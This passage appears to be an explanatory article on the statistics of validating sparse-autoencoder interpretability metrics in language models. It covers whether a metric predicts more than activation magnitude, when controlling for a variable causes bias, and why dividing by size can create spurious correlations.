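# Testing whether an interpretability metric predicts more than activation magnitude or frequency

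## Interpretability metrics and the size variables they must beat

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of neural networks through their internal parts. A large language model has too many parts to inspect one by one, so researchers use interpretability metrics. A metric gives each part a number meant to show, for example, how much the part matters to the model's output or whether an engineer can adjust it without side effects. Researchers who propose a metric usually validate it by showing that it predicts a separately measured outcome. The standard objection is that the metric only tracks size, meaning how strongly or often a part activates. Switching off a part that is large in this sense tends to have a large effect, so any metric that rises with activation will predict that effect, whatever else it measures.

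### Hidden states and latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it represents each token by a hidden state h, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. Single neurons, the obvious parts to study, rarely have a single meaning. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that combines many neurons.

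A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to pull those directions apart. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list of activations, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds h from the few that remain:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_F d_F

Each of the F units is a latent. Its nonnegative activation a gives its strength at the current token. Its decoder direction d is the fixed vector it contributes, and b is a constant. Training reduces the squared distance between h and its reconstruction while keeping the activations sparse, through either a penalty or a hard rule. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The main experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used a k of 64 and an F of 16,384, so more than 99% of the activations were zero at any given token.

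Three quantities describe how large a latent is. Activation frequency is the share of tokens on which it is active. Activation magnitude is how strongly it is active. Gerasimov and colleagues average magnitude only over the tokens where the latent is active, because averaging over all tokens would multiply that figure by the frequency and so mix the two variables. Perturbation norm, ‖a·d‖, is the length of the vector a·d, which is the latent's whole contribution to the hidden state.

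Many SAEs have decoder directions d of length one, so the perturbation norm equals the activation a. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, impose this constraint so that they can compare magnitudes across latents and training runs. Without a constraint like this, the comparison would mean little, because doubling d and halving a leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

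Even frequency varies with the protocol, so two papers that both control for it may be controlling for rather different numbers. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, looks only at the last token of each of 2,048 passages and counts any activation above 0.000001, whereas Lim and colleagues count over 1.31 million tokens.

### Ablation, steering and stability

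The most common outcome is an ablation effect. The researcher removes a latent's contribution from the hidden state, lets the model finish its computation, and records how far the output has moved. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, writes the operation as

h ← h − a·d

and compares the model's probabilities for the next token before (p) and after (p′) by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all tokens of p·log(p/p′). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use the rise in cross-entropy instead, which is the model's average surprise at the token that actually comes next. They take as their baseline the model running on the SAE's reconstruction. Removing a single latent from GPT-2 in this way can raise its perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy,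 by 17%.

Steering changes the hidden state h to h + α·d, where d is a latent's direction and α is a strength that the researcher chooses. Duan sets α to 1 and studies two side effects, instability and collateral spread. Steering changes the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, and instability is how much the direction of that change varies from passage to passage. Collateral spread is the number of latents in a later layer whose activations shift by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the logits.

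A third outcome, which requires no intervention, is whether a latent reappears when the SAE is retrained with a different seed, the number that sets its random starting weights. Different seeds give different sets of latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of latents recurred across seeds in an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. Gerasimov and colleagues scored this recurrence for individual latents. They trained 96 SAEs that differed only in seed and took one as the anchor. For each latent in the anchor, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) A latent that reappears in nearly every run is stable.

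### Why size predicts so much

An ablation effect depends on activation magnitude by construction, because ablating a latent subtracts a·d, which grows with the activation a. According to Noël, researchers nearly always ablate a latent at the token where it fires hardest, which also makes the intervention as large as possible for that latent.

How the size of the edit carries through to the outcome takes a short derivation. For a small edit, the change in any output F is approximately the edit multiplied by the gradient of F, the vector that gives F's sensitivity to each entry of h. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use this first-order effect as their target for choosing latents. For an ablation it is

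change in F ≈ −a · (d·∇F)

The factor a is how much of the latent was present. The factor in brackets is the model's sensitivity along the latent's direction, which an interpretability metric is usually meant to measure.

With KL divergence as the outcome, size counts for more still. As *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) sets out, the KL divergence behaves locally like the square of the size of the change in the logits. If s stands for the spread in the logits that one unit of movement along d produces, then

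KL ≈ ½ a²s², and so log KL ≈ 2 log a + 2 log s − log 2

Doubling the activation roughly quadruples the effect. The right-hand form also shows that a metric unrelated to s will still correlate with log KL merely by tracking log a, unless strongly active latents happen to lie along directions to which the model is less sensitive.

Frequency predicts the ablation effect through magnitude, because latents that fire often also tend to fire strongly. Noël sorted latents from Google's small Gemma models into ten groups by activation frequency and found a median perturbation norm of 3.60 in the rarest group and 14.76 in the most frequent, a ratio of 4.1. At equal sensitivity, the squared relation would turn that ratio into a seventeenfold difference in KL divergence, even if the latents did not differ in what they do. Once Noël accounted for magnitude, frequency no longer predicted the ablation effect,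 and dividing by the perturbation norm reversed the result of one comparison.

These approximations hold for small edits, and a full ablation may not be small. The altered hidden state passes through further nonlinear layers, which can damp or amplify the change. Guo and colleagues give an example in which the size of an edit was a poor guide to its effect. Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 when completing a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating one latent barely changed that probability, while ablating another raised it to 0.403 with an edit only a quarter as large. They chose the example after the fact as an illustration, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

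Magnitude also tends to multiply a latent's effect rather than add a fixed amount to it. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied latents that respond to one word and its variants. They paired each with other latents of similar size at the same positions and compared the damage from ablation. The word-specific latents did more damage, and the difference widened with activation. The rank-biserial correlation, which is 1 when the difference always runs the same way and 0 when it balances out, rose from 0.27–0.43 in the quarter of latents with the lowest activations to 0.69–0.83 in the highest quarter. A real difference between latents is easier to see where activations are large, which is one reason a metric's apparent success can depend on which latents its proposers sampled.

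Very large activations cause a further distortion. In the middle layers of many models, a few extreme values concentrate between 70% and 99.9% of the hidden states' variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan found that TopK SAEs reconstruct this direction from several latents whose remaining components cancel one another. Ablating one of these latents breaks the cancellation and badly damages the output. In the affected models, an average of 47 of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects had no counterpart in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents drawn at random. A metric that predicted those top 50 would mostly be predicting which latents happened to arise in one training run.

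The confound also appears outside language models. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (Cao, Li and Zhu, 2026) examined SAEs for models of electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of electrical activity in the brain. Removing the alpha band (8–12 Hz) from the input changed the latents' activity 7.33 times as much as removing an equally wide band at 30–34 Hz. But removing the alpha band also changes the signal itself far more, so the larger effect does not by itself show that the latents track alpha rhythms.

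Stability across seeds is measured by matching decoder directions, without using activations, but size still predicts it. Gerasimov and colleagues report that stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Lim and colleagues measured how well each size variable separates the two groups by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one, where 0.5 is chance. Frequency alone reached 0.610 and mean activation alone 0.780, so beating only frequency is a weaker test than beating mean activation. Size is not obviously a nuisance variable here, since a latent may be both strong and reproducible because it corresponds to something the model uses.

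In steering, if every direction has length one and α is fixed, all the edits are the same length, however strongly the latents activate on ordinary text. Duan still tests every predictor against frequency and magnitude baselines, because a latent's natural activation could be related to how cleanly it steers.

### Correlation, regression and third variables

A correlation r measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. A regression fits an equation that predicts one variable from others, such as y = β₀ + β₁m. The residual is the observed value minus the predicted one, which is the part the equation leaves unexplained. A partial correlation is the correlation between the residuals of two variables after each is regressed on the same third variable.

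How a third variable affects a correlation depends on its causal position. The textbook chapter *Directed Acyclic Graphs* describes a confounder as a variable that determines both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so produces a correlation that is not a causal effect. A mediator lies on the causal path from one variable to the other. Magnitude is a mediator if the property a metric measures makes a latent activate strongly, and the strong activation makes the ablation effect large.

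A collider is a common effect of both variables. Suppose a website lists only latents with either a high metric score or a large ablation effect. Among the listed latents, the two will tend to look negatively related, even if they are unrelated in the SAE as a whole, because a latent with a low score is listed only if its effect is large. Controlling for a confounder removes a distortion, but *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation*, an introduction to causal graphs for psychologists, warns against controlling for colliders or mediators.

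### An example with 300 latents

Suppose that a researcher proposes a new metric and tests it on 300 latents, the number that Duan sampled from each model. For every latent there are three values:

- m, the logarithm of its mean activation over the tokens where it fires
- x, its score on the new metric
- y, the logarithm of its mean ablation effect, in KL divergence, over the same tokens

The logarithms turn the product in the KL formula into a sum, and they keep a handful of enormous latents from dominating the result. The researcher then standardizes each variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and finds these correlations:

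r(x,m) = 0.7  r(y,m) = 0.8  r(x,y) = 0.7

The abstract would report the last figure, the 0.7 correlation between the metric and the ablation effect. With 300 independent latents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.75, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. But magnitude, which the SAE already provides, correlates with the ablation effect at 0.8, and the metric's correlation with magnitude is also 0.7.

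The metric's proposer will read the 0.7 correlation between x and y as evidence that x picks out directions to which the model is sensitive. A sceptic will answer that x is a stand-in for m, which is already built into y, and will want to control for m. Someone else may object that if the property x measures is what makes these latents activate strongly, controlling for m also removes part of what the metric got right. All three interpretations are based on the same three correlations, so it is unclear what the 0.7 shows.

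## Deciding whether magnitude should be controlled

The proposer, the sceptic and the objector disagree about the 300 latents because they have different claims in mind. Controlling for magnitude is right for some of these claims but can be wrong for others. For a causal claim, the answer also depends on why magnitude is related to the metric, which we can't determine from the correlations.

### Three claims about a metric

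A prediction claim is that the metric improves predictions of a latent's ablation effect when the latent's activation magnitude is already known. The test compares the accuracy of two predictions on held-out latents, one from magnitude m alone and one from m and the metric x together. The gain in accuracy from adding x is the metric's incremental value. Both predictions should include magnitude, whatever its causal role, because the claim is about what the metric adds to it.

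An equal-size claim is that, among latents of the same magnitude, those with higher scores have larger effects. Researchers can test it by comparing latents that match on m but differ on x. A partial correlation is a rougher version of this comparison because it assumes that relationships are linear and the same at every magnitude. If higher-scoring latents of the same magnitude have smaller effects, the score fails this test but could still improve a prediction.

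A causal claim is that the property the score measures makes the ablation effect large. That property might be how many components in later layers read from the latent's direction. The most direct test is to change the property and see whether the effect changes. Researchers who cannot do this have to estimate the property's influence from unmodified latents, and the right controls then depend on which variables affect which others.

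One of these claims can hold without the others. If a property increases the ablation effect solely by making latents activate more strongly, the causal claim is true, but the metric adds no predictive information for someone who already knows the magnitudes. An engineer deciding which latents to inspect can ignore such a metric, but a researcher trying to explain why some latents matter more than others still needs it.

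### Confounder, mediator, collider or component

A bad control is a control variable that moves an estimate away from the quantity the claim is about. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2024), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, work through 18 small causal diagrams and derive what a linear regression returns with and without the control in each. Their rule is that a good set of controls blocks every path that links the two variables without being part of the causal effect, leaves the causal paths alone, and opens no new path. Magnitude can occupy at least four positions:

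- confounder: x ← m → y
- mediator: x → m → y
- collider: x → m ← y, or x → m ← u → y, where u is something nobody measured
- component: x = m·g, where g is the rest of the metric's formula

An arrow out of x represents an effect of the property, since the score has no effects. An arrow from magnitude into x may mean that magnitude changes the property, or that it changes only the score.

Magnitude would be a confounder if, for example, the metric were a rating of how clear a latent's meaning is, and strongly active latents gave the rater clearer examples. Magnitude would then raise the score, and it raises the ablation effect by construction. Controlling for it is correct. With standardized variables, the regression coefficient of y on x with m held constant is

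β = [r(x,y) − r(x,m)·r(y,m)] / [1 − r(x,m)²]

For the 300 latents, this gives (0.7 − 0.7 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.49), or 0.27. If magnitude is the only confounder, raising the property by one standard deviation raises the log ablation effect by 0.27 standard deviations, and the other 0.43 of the original 0.70 came from magnitude.

If magnitude is instead a mediator, and nothing else confounds the relation, the property's total effect is 0.70, and 0.27 is only the part that does not pass through magnitude. Reporting 0.27 as the total effect would be the mistake that Cinelli and colleagues call overcontrol bias. The regression output is the same in both cases, so it would not reveal the mistake.

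A cleaner example has r(x,m) = 0.8, r(y,m) = 0.8 and r(x,y) = 0.64. The partial correlation is

r(x,y | m) = [r(x,y) − r(x,m)·r(y,m)] / √[(1 − r(x,m)²)(1 − r(y,m)²)]

and its numerator is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8, which is zero. Suppose first that magnitude is a confounder that moves both x and y by 0.8 standard deviations for each standard deviation of its own. That alone produces a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between them, and changing the property would do nothing to the ablation effect. Now suppose that the property raises magnitude by 0.8, which in turn raises the effect by 0.8. The correlation is again 0.64, but this time changing the property by one standard deviation changes the ablation effect by 0.64. Both accounts imply the same three correlations, so the data cannot tell them apart. Measuring more latents would pin the correlations down more precisely and leave the ambiguity as it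 was.

Outside knowledge can sometimes rule out a causal account. If a researcher computes a score from the decoder weights alone, the score cannot depend on how strongly a latent fires on the evaluation text. That removes one possible arrow from m to x, although the same training run shaped both the weights and the activations. An experiment that sets the magnitude directly can rule out more accounts.

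A researcher may also want only the part of the effect that doesn't go through magnitude. Controlling for magnitude isolates that part, but only if no unmeasured variable affects both magnitude and the outcome. Suppose that a property x raises magnitude m by 0.6, m raises the outcome y by 0.5, and an unmeasured u raises both m and y by 0.5. The total effect of x is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and its direct effect is zero. With m in the regression, the formula that Cinelli and colleagues give for this diagram puts the coefficient on x at −(0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.36), or −0.23. The property would therefore appear to lower the outcome, even though its total effect is to raise it.

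The reason is that magnitude is also a collider in this example, meaning that x and u both affect it. Among latents of the same magnitude, those with a higher x therefore have a lower u on average, and a lower u means a smaller effect.

The same thing can produce a relation where none exists. Let x and y be independent, and let m = x + y + noise, where x, y and the noise each have a variance of one. Then m has a variance of three and correlates with x and with y at 1/√3, about 0.58. The correlation of x and y is zero, but the partial correlation is

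(0 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = −0.5

This metric has no causal connection to the ablation effect, and at equal magnitude its higher-scoring latents have smaller effects. It still passes the test for a prediction claim. Magnitude alone explains a third of the variance in the ablation effect, and adding the metric raises this to half, because subtracting the metric from magnitude removes a part of magnitude that is unrelated to the effect. This gain would hold up on new latents, but it is not evidence for the causal claim.

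Whether magnitude is a collider in an SAE depends on what determines it. Ordinary SAE training rewards reconstruction, so the ablation effect has no obvious way to influence the activations. But Noël notes that some training objectives select for downstream effect. In an SAE trained that way, a direction's importance to the output could help determine how strongly its latent fires. The version with an unmeasured u doesn't require a special objective, because u can be any feature of the network or the text that makes a latent both fire strongly and have a large effect on the output.

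Cinelli and colleagues illustrate this version with an example from epidemiology. Babies of smokers have a higher risk of dying than babies of non-smokers, but among babies of low birth weight the relation is reversed. Smoking lowers birth weight, but so do more dangerous conditions such as birth defects. Among babies of low birth weight, those of non-smokers are therefore more likely to have one of these conditions. Comparing latents of equal magnitude can mislead in the same way whenever something other than the property the metric measures also affects both magnitude and the outcome.

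Magnitude is a less harmful bad control when the outcome affects magnitude and x influences magnitude only through the outcome. Controlling for it then distorts the size of the estimated effect, but the estimate is still zero when the true effect is zero, so it can still be used to test whether there is any effect.

The component position is different because the link between m and x is a matter of definition. Activation times gradient multiplies a latent's activation by the gradient of the output along its direction, which makes it the first-order estimate of the ablation effect from the previous section. Taking logarithms of absolute values gives

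log |x| = log a + log |g|

Controlling for log a therefore tests the gradient, not the product. This is the right test of the claim that the gradient finds directions to which the model is sensitive. But if the claim is that the product can replace running the ablation and takes less compute, controlling for activation removes one of the product's two factors.

The product still has to predict KL better than activation alone does. Suppose that log KL = 2 log a + 2 log s, as in the previous section's approximation, and that log a and log s are independent with equal variances. Activation alone then correlates with log KL at 0.71. The product would correlate at 1 if the gradient matched the true sensitivity s exactly, but it would still correlate at 0.5 if the gradient were pure noise of the same variance. A reader who had not seen the 0.71 might mistake that 0.5 for a modest success.

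### Controlling as a precaution

Wysocki, Lawson and Rhemtulla argue in *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification*, a paper addressed to psychologists, that an inappropriate control can leave an estimate more biased than no control at all. They object to the common practice of adding controls on the view that a result is safer if it survives more of them, and they report that published studies rarely justify their choice of controls. They recommend that researchers propose and defend a causal structure that includes the outcome, the predictors and the plausible confounders. The examples above support their argument. An adjusted estimate can be too small, have the wrong sign, or show a relation that does not exist, so it cannot serve as a cautious lower bound.

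Controlling for a variable can increase bias even when the variable precedes the metric. Suppose magnitude m affects the metric x but affects the outcome y only through x, and an unmeasured variable confounds x and y. Controlling for m then removes unconfounded variation in x and leaves the confounded variation. Cinelli and colleagues show that in a linear model this multiplies the existing bias by 1/(1 − r(x,m)²). In the 300 latents, x and m have a correlation of 0.7, so the factor is 1.96 and the bias would nearly double.

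This cannot happen with an ordinary ablation, where the outcome depends on magnitude by construction. It could happen when steering with fixed-length edits, so controlling for magnitude there needs a separate justification.

### Keeping only the large latents

A researcher can condition on magnitude by filtering latents, without putting magnitude in a regression. Most studies drop latents that never fire on the evaluation text, and some keep only the strongest. Cinelli and colleagues point out that selecting on a bad control also causes bias, though this bias may differ in size and sign from the bias caused by adjusting for the control.

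In the collider example, where x and y are independent, dropping the tenth of latents with the lowest m gives x and y a correlation of about −0.11 if all the variables are normally distributed. Keeping only the top half gives −0.27, and keeping only the top tenth gives −0.38. A regression on the remaining latents would include no explicit control for magnitude, so a reader could easily conclude that magnitude had not been controlled at all. Any validation report should therefore state the proportion of latents dropped and the rule for dropping them.

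Noël compared six SAEs trained from the same starting weights. To measure each latent at the same tokens in every SAE, Noël had to discard latents that had no token on which they fired in all six. This selection left 55% of the latents for Gemma 2 2B and 35% for Gemma 3 1B. Noël applied the same filter to both sides of the main comparison, so it could not have created the difference between them.

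Noël then checked what the filter had removed. For Gemma 3 1B, some latents qualified only once the evaluation text was sixteen times longer. Disagreement between SAEs about a latent's effect accounted for 32.3% of the variance for these latents, against 10.6% for those that had qualified from the start. By keeping latents with a smaller share of disagreement, the filter biased the results against Noël's conclusion that the choice of token causes much of the disagreement, but in another study it could as easily have biased them in favor of the conclusion.

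### When output confidence is the rival

The simple quantity that a metric must beat is sometimes something other than activation magnitude. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the entries of a hidden state, to see whether it could detect a language model's mistakes. The unit is a token, the metric is the probe's score at that token, and the outcome is the cross-entropy loss for that one prediction.

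The obvious alternative explanation for a metric's ability to predict loss is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its top guess. When the top guess is right, the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, so any score that tracks confidence will predict loss. Carmichael controlled for confidence and for activation norm, the length of the hidden state, by computing partial correlations on ranks. Another control was logit entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens.

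| Controls | GPT-2 124M | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Activation norm | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Confidence | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Confidence and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Confidence, norm and logit entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

In GPT-2, confidence accounts for nearly half of the correlation and activation norm for none of it. A researcher who followed the usual advice and controlled only for magnitude would have reported an undiminished correlation of 0.514 and missed the effect of confidence. Across 14 models, controlling for both confidence and norm removed between 43.8% and 75.8% of the correlation, averaging 60.3%. In Pythia, controlling for norm alone raised the correlation, which also shows that an adjusted figure is not necessarily conservative.

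Carmichael trained the probe to predict whether the loss was higher than expected from confidence and norm, then evaluated it with the same two controls. This could be circular, so he ran several checks. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.014 on average, and fitting the adjustment on separate documents changed the results by at most 0.017. He also reports that simple activation statistics fail under these controls. One of them is activation norm, which scored −0.002, but it was bound to fail because norm is one of the controls.

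These controls are the right ones for a monitoring claim, which is a claim about prediction. Running the model already produces its confidence, so the probe is useful only for what it predicts beyond that. Logit entropy comes from the same output and should be controlled too, so 0.211 is a fairer figure than 0.289. Carmichael also trained a small network to predict the loss from the final layer's hidden state. With that prediction controlled along with confidence and norm, GPT-2's correlation was 0.140.

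The practical gain is even smaller than these figures suggest. Carmichael counted a token as an error if its loss was above the median, then let the probe and the confidence score each flag 10% of tokens. 10.8% of all errors were flagged by the probe but not by the confidence score. Replacing the probe with a random ranking would have given 8.1%, because any second monitor flags some tokens that the first does not. When each flagged 20% of tokens, the figures were 14.9% and 13.0%. A more direct test would compare how many errors confidence and the probe catch together with how many confidence catches alone, using the same total number of flags. On confident but false answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the probe was close to chance in all three models, with AUROCs of 0.499, 0.556 and 0.568.

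The uncontrolled figure of 0.514 is more relevant to a claim about representation, such as the claim that the hidden state in a middle layer contains information about how likely the model is to be wrong. The later layers compute the model's confidence from that hidden state, so confidence is a mediator between the hidden state and the loss. Controlling for it removes whatever information the model passed on to its output, which may be exactly the information the model uses. The 0.514 may even be too low, since Carmichael trained the probe to detect what confidence leaves out.

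The 0.289 is also hard to interpret for this purpose in the other direction. Confidence depends on both the middle layer's hidden state and what later layers add, and those additions also affect the loss. This is the collider pattern with an unmeasured u, so some of the 0.289 could come from the adjustment. The shuffled labels do not rule this out, because shuffling destroys every relation between the hidden state and the loss, including any that the adjustment creates. This does not matter for monitoring, where a real gain in prediction is useful whatever its source.

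Neither figure supports the causal claim that the model relies on this information. Carmichael says explicitly that the probe measures what a linear readout can extract, not what the model's computation uses. Showing that the model uses the information would require intervening on the hidden state.

### Alignment with the output vocabulary

Carmichael's control removed a rival explanation. Noël considers a control that, in his view, would remove the finding. A language model computes its logits by comparing the last hidden state with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. A latent whose direction lines up with the differences between those vectors can change the logits directly, without any later layer processing it. Noël measures this alignment as

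√(dᵀCd)

where C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. The result is the spread of the changes that a unit step along d makes to the logits directly.

Alignment predicted the ablation effect with a rank correlation of 0.375 in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma models, and 0.264 in an SAE that Noël trained. In control SAEs, whose directions were not freely learned during training, the correlations were close to zero (−0.063 and 0.004). The latent with the largest effect raises the logits for the letter k, and its effect was 12 times the second largest.

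Noël argues against removing alignment from a metric before testing it against ablation, because in samples of realistic size alignment reflects meaning and adjusting for it removes signal. The case for adjusting is that ablation gives high scores to latents that take a shortcut to the output. Noël estimates that the trivially aligned latents are roughly the top 20 of 16,384. He argues that a sample of 240 does not reach them, and that 90% of the 20 most aligned latents in such a sample are word-like.

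The sampling part of this argument is too strong. A random draw of 240 latents from 16,384 has about a 26% chance of including at least one of the top 20, and a draw of 1,500 would include nearly two on average. One extreme latent could distort a mean but would barely change a rank correlation, so the correlation of 0.375 probably does not depend on the trivial cases.

A harder problem is that a latent for the word "river" may be meaningful and still owe its whole effect to a shortcut, the direct route of raising the logit for "river". Whether to adjust for the direct route therefore depends on the claim. If a metric is supposed to predict what an ablation does to the output, the direct route is part of the effect, and Noël is right that removing it discards signal. In the approximation from the previous section, alignment is the direct part of s, the sensitivity that such a metric is meant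 to capture. But if the claim is that the metric finds latents that later layers use in their computations, the direct route is a rival explanation, and the sceptic is right to want it removed.

The correlation also depends on which outcome is measured. Noël computed several outcomes from the same ablations in 1,500 cases. Alignment correlated at 0.295 with raw KL divergence, 0.328 with KL divergence per unit of perturbation norm, 0.232 with the change in the top token's probability, and 0.100 with whether the top token changed at all. The last correlation may be low partly because the top token changed in only 1.7% to 11% of cases.

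The results by depth cast doubt on the shortcut explanation. If alignment worked through the direct route, it should predict best in the deepest layers, where little computation remains to interfere. But the correlations fell from 0.358 at layer 5 and 0.339 at layer 12 to 0.031 at layer 19 and 0.145 at layer 24, with 300 latents at each depth. Noël checked whether alignment or the ablation effect varied less in the deeper layers. Neither did, and he leaves the pattern unexplained. This weakens the sceptic's case for adjusting for alignment. It also weakens the case for treating alignment as harmless, because nobody knows what explains the correlation. Noël's advice to report the estimate both with and without the adjustment is better supported than his argument that the adjustment loses signal.

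A control can also make sense in one SAE and not in another. SAEs sometimes split a concept between latents with nearly identical directions, so ablating one leaves the concept partly in place. Noël found that a latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour correlated with its ablation effect at 0.220 in Gemma Scope, but at only 0.078 and 0.060 in two SAEs of his own, which had fewer near-duplicates. The positive sign is odd, since a surviving duplicate should make the effect smaller. When he fitted the same adjustment to a control SAE, the slope was 2.506 with a p-value of 0.82, so subtracting it would have adjusted the control latents for noise. He therefore recommends adjusting only the SAE in which the relation exists. This avoids adjusting for noise, but it means using a correlation with the outcome to choose which latents get the control, and confounders, mediators and colliders all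 correlate with the outcome.

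## Dividing by magnitude

The simplest way to control for magnitude is to divide by it. For ablations, Noël recommends reporting KL divergence per unit of perturbation norm, because the raw figures come from edits of different sizes. Division takes one line of code and gives every latent its own adjusted value. But it assumes that the outcome grows in proportion to magnitude, and since 1897 researchers in other fields have published cases where that assumption fails.

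### When a ratio removes size

Suppose that an outcome y follows a straight line in size m, apart from an error e:

y = α + βm + e

Dividing both sides by m gives

y/m = β + α/m + e/m

If the intercept α is zero, the ratio averages β at every size. If α is positive, the ratio is inflated for small units and falls towards β as they get larger. *Statistical considerations regarding the use of ratios to adjust data* (Allison, Paultre and colleagues, 1995) shows that, for normally distributed variables, the ratio is uncorrelated with its denominator if and only if the intercept is zero.

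Tanner (1949), in *The Construction of Normal Standards for Cardiac Output in Man*, found doctors making this mistake about hearts. They judged a patient's stroke volume, the blood that the heart pumps in one beat, by dividing it by body weight. In 50 healthy young men, the best-fitting line was

stroke volume (ml) = 79.5 + 0.32 × weight (kg)

The men averaged a stroke volume of 102 ml and a weight of 70.3 kg, so a per-weight standard would set the norm at 1.45 ml per kilogram. For a 90 kg man, this norm is 131 ml, whereas the line gives 108 ml. The lightest man, at 48.2 kg and 85 ml, was 22% above the per-weight norm but 10% below the line. The heaviest, at 90.9 kg and 94 ml, was 29% below the per-weight norm but only 13% below the line. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) quotes a companion paper in which Tanner suggested that many patients with supposedly deviant values had "no more formidable a disease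 than statistical artefact".

An intercept that doesn't differ significantly from zero is not enough to justify dividing. Allison and colleagues showed this with ten constructed data points in which the two variables were uncorrelated and the intercept of 2.19 was not significant (p = 0.061). The ratio still correlated with its own denominator at −0.675 (p = 0.032), so dividing had created a dependence on size where there was none. Subtracting the estimated intercept from y before dividing avoids the problem, provided that the relation is a straight line.

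### Two ratios with the same denominator

Division can also create a correlation between two variables when a researcher divides both by the same quantity. Karl Pearson described this in 1897 and called it spurious correlation. Let x, y and z be independent positive quantities with the same relative spread V, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Write u, v and w for their proportional deviations from their means, so that each has a variance of V². When V is small, the proportional deviations of the two ratios are approximately

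x/z: u − w  y/z: v − w

The two differences share only w, so their covariance is V². Each has a variance of 2V². Therefore

r(x/z, y/z) ≈ V²/(2V²) = 0.5

The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* illustrates this with measurements of three bones of the human skeleton. If someone groups the measurements in threes at random, the ratios of two of the bones to the third still correlate at about 0.5.

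The correlation depends on how much the denominator varies. For independent quantities with different relative spreads, the same calculation gives

r(x/z, y/z) ≈ V_z² / √[(V_x² + V_z²)(V_y² + V_z²)]

If two ratios share a denominator that varies three times as much as each numerator, the denominator alone produces a correlation of 0.9 between them. Activation magnitude differs widely between latents, so dividing both a metric and an outcome by it risks creating a spurious correlation.

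Franz works through a better-known example, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman invented in 1952. A researcher notices that counties with more storks have more babies. Larger counties have more of both, so the researcher divides both counts by the number of women and finds that the birth rate still rises with the stork rate. In Neyman's data, a line fitted to the number of babies against the number of women predicts about ten babies in a county with no women.

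Some simpler numbers show how such an intercept does the damage. Suppose that, apart from independent scatter, a county with w women (in some suitable unit) has 10 + 3w babies and 2 + w storks. Then

babies/w = 3 + 10/w  storks/w = 1 + 2/w

Both rates are high in small counties and low in large ones, so they correlate. A regression of babies on both women and storks would give storks a coefficient of about zero. Pearson's bones are the extreme case because the numerators do not depend on the denominator at all, so the slope is zero and only the intercept remains.

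The intercept that matters is that of the line through the observed range, which can differ from zero even though a county without women has no babies. Franz points out that the relation can be curved outside the range of the data. A car that has not moved has burned no fuel, but short trips use disproportionately more fuel than long ones, so fuel per kilometre is a misleading way to compare a car used for short trips with one used for long trips.

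Dividing by a variable and controlling for it by regression can therefore give opposite answers. In an invented dietary example from Allison and colleagues, calories from fat and calories from sugar correlate at 0.15, and their partial correlation is zero once total calories are held constant. Yet the percentages of calories from fat and from sugar correlate strongly. Allison and colleagues put this correlation at 0.86, although Pearson's formula gives about 0.7 from the means and standard deviations they list. In *Correlation and Regression Estimates when the Data are Ratios*, Kuh and Meyer (1955) derived the exact conditions under which the correlation of two ratios equals the partial correlation of their numerators. A researcher who reports the first as if it were the second assumes that those conditions hold.

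### The case for ratios

Kronmal (1993), in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, recommends avoiding ratios in regression altogether. This goes further than the algebra requires. The sociologists Firebaugh and Gibbs argued in 1985 that dividing by a confounding size variable does not itself introduce bias. Take a regression of an outcome y on size m and a metric x, and divide every term by m:

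y = α + βm + γx + e

y/m = α·(1/m) + β + γ·(x/m) + e/m

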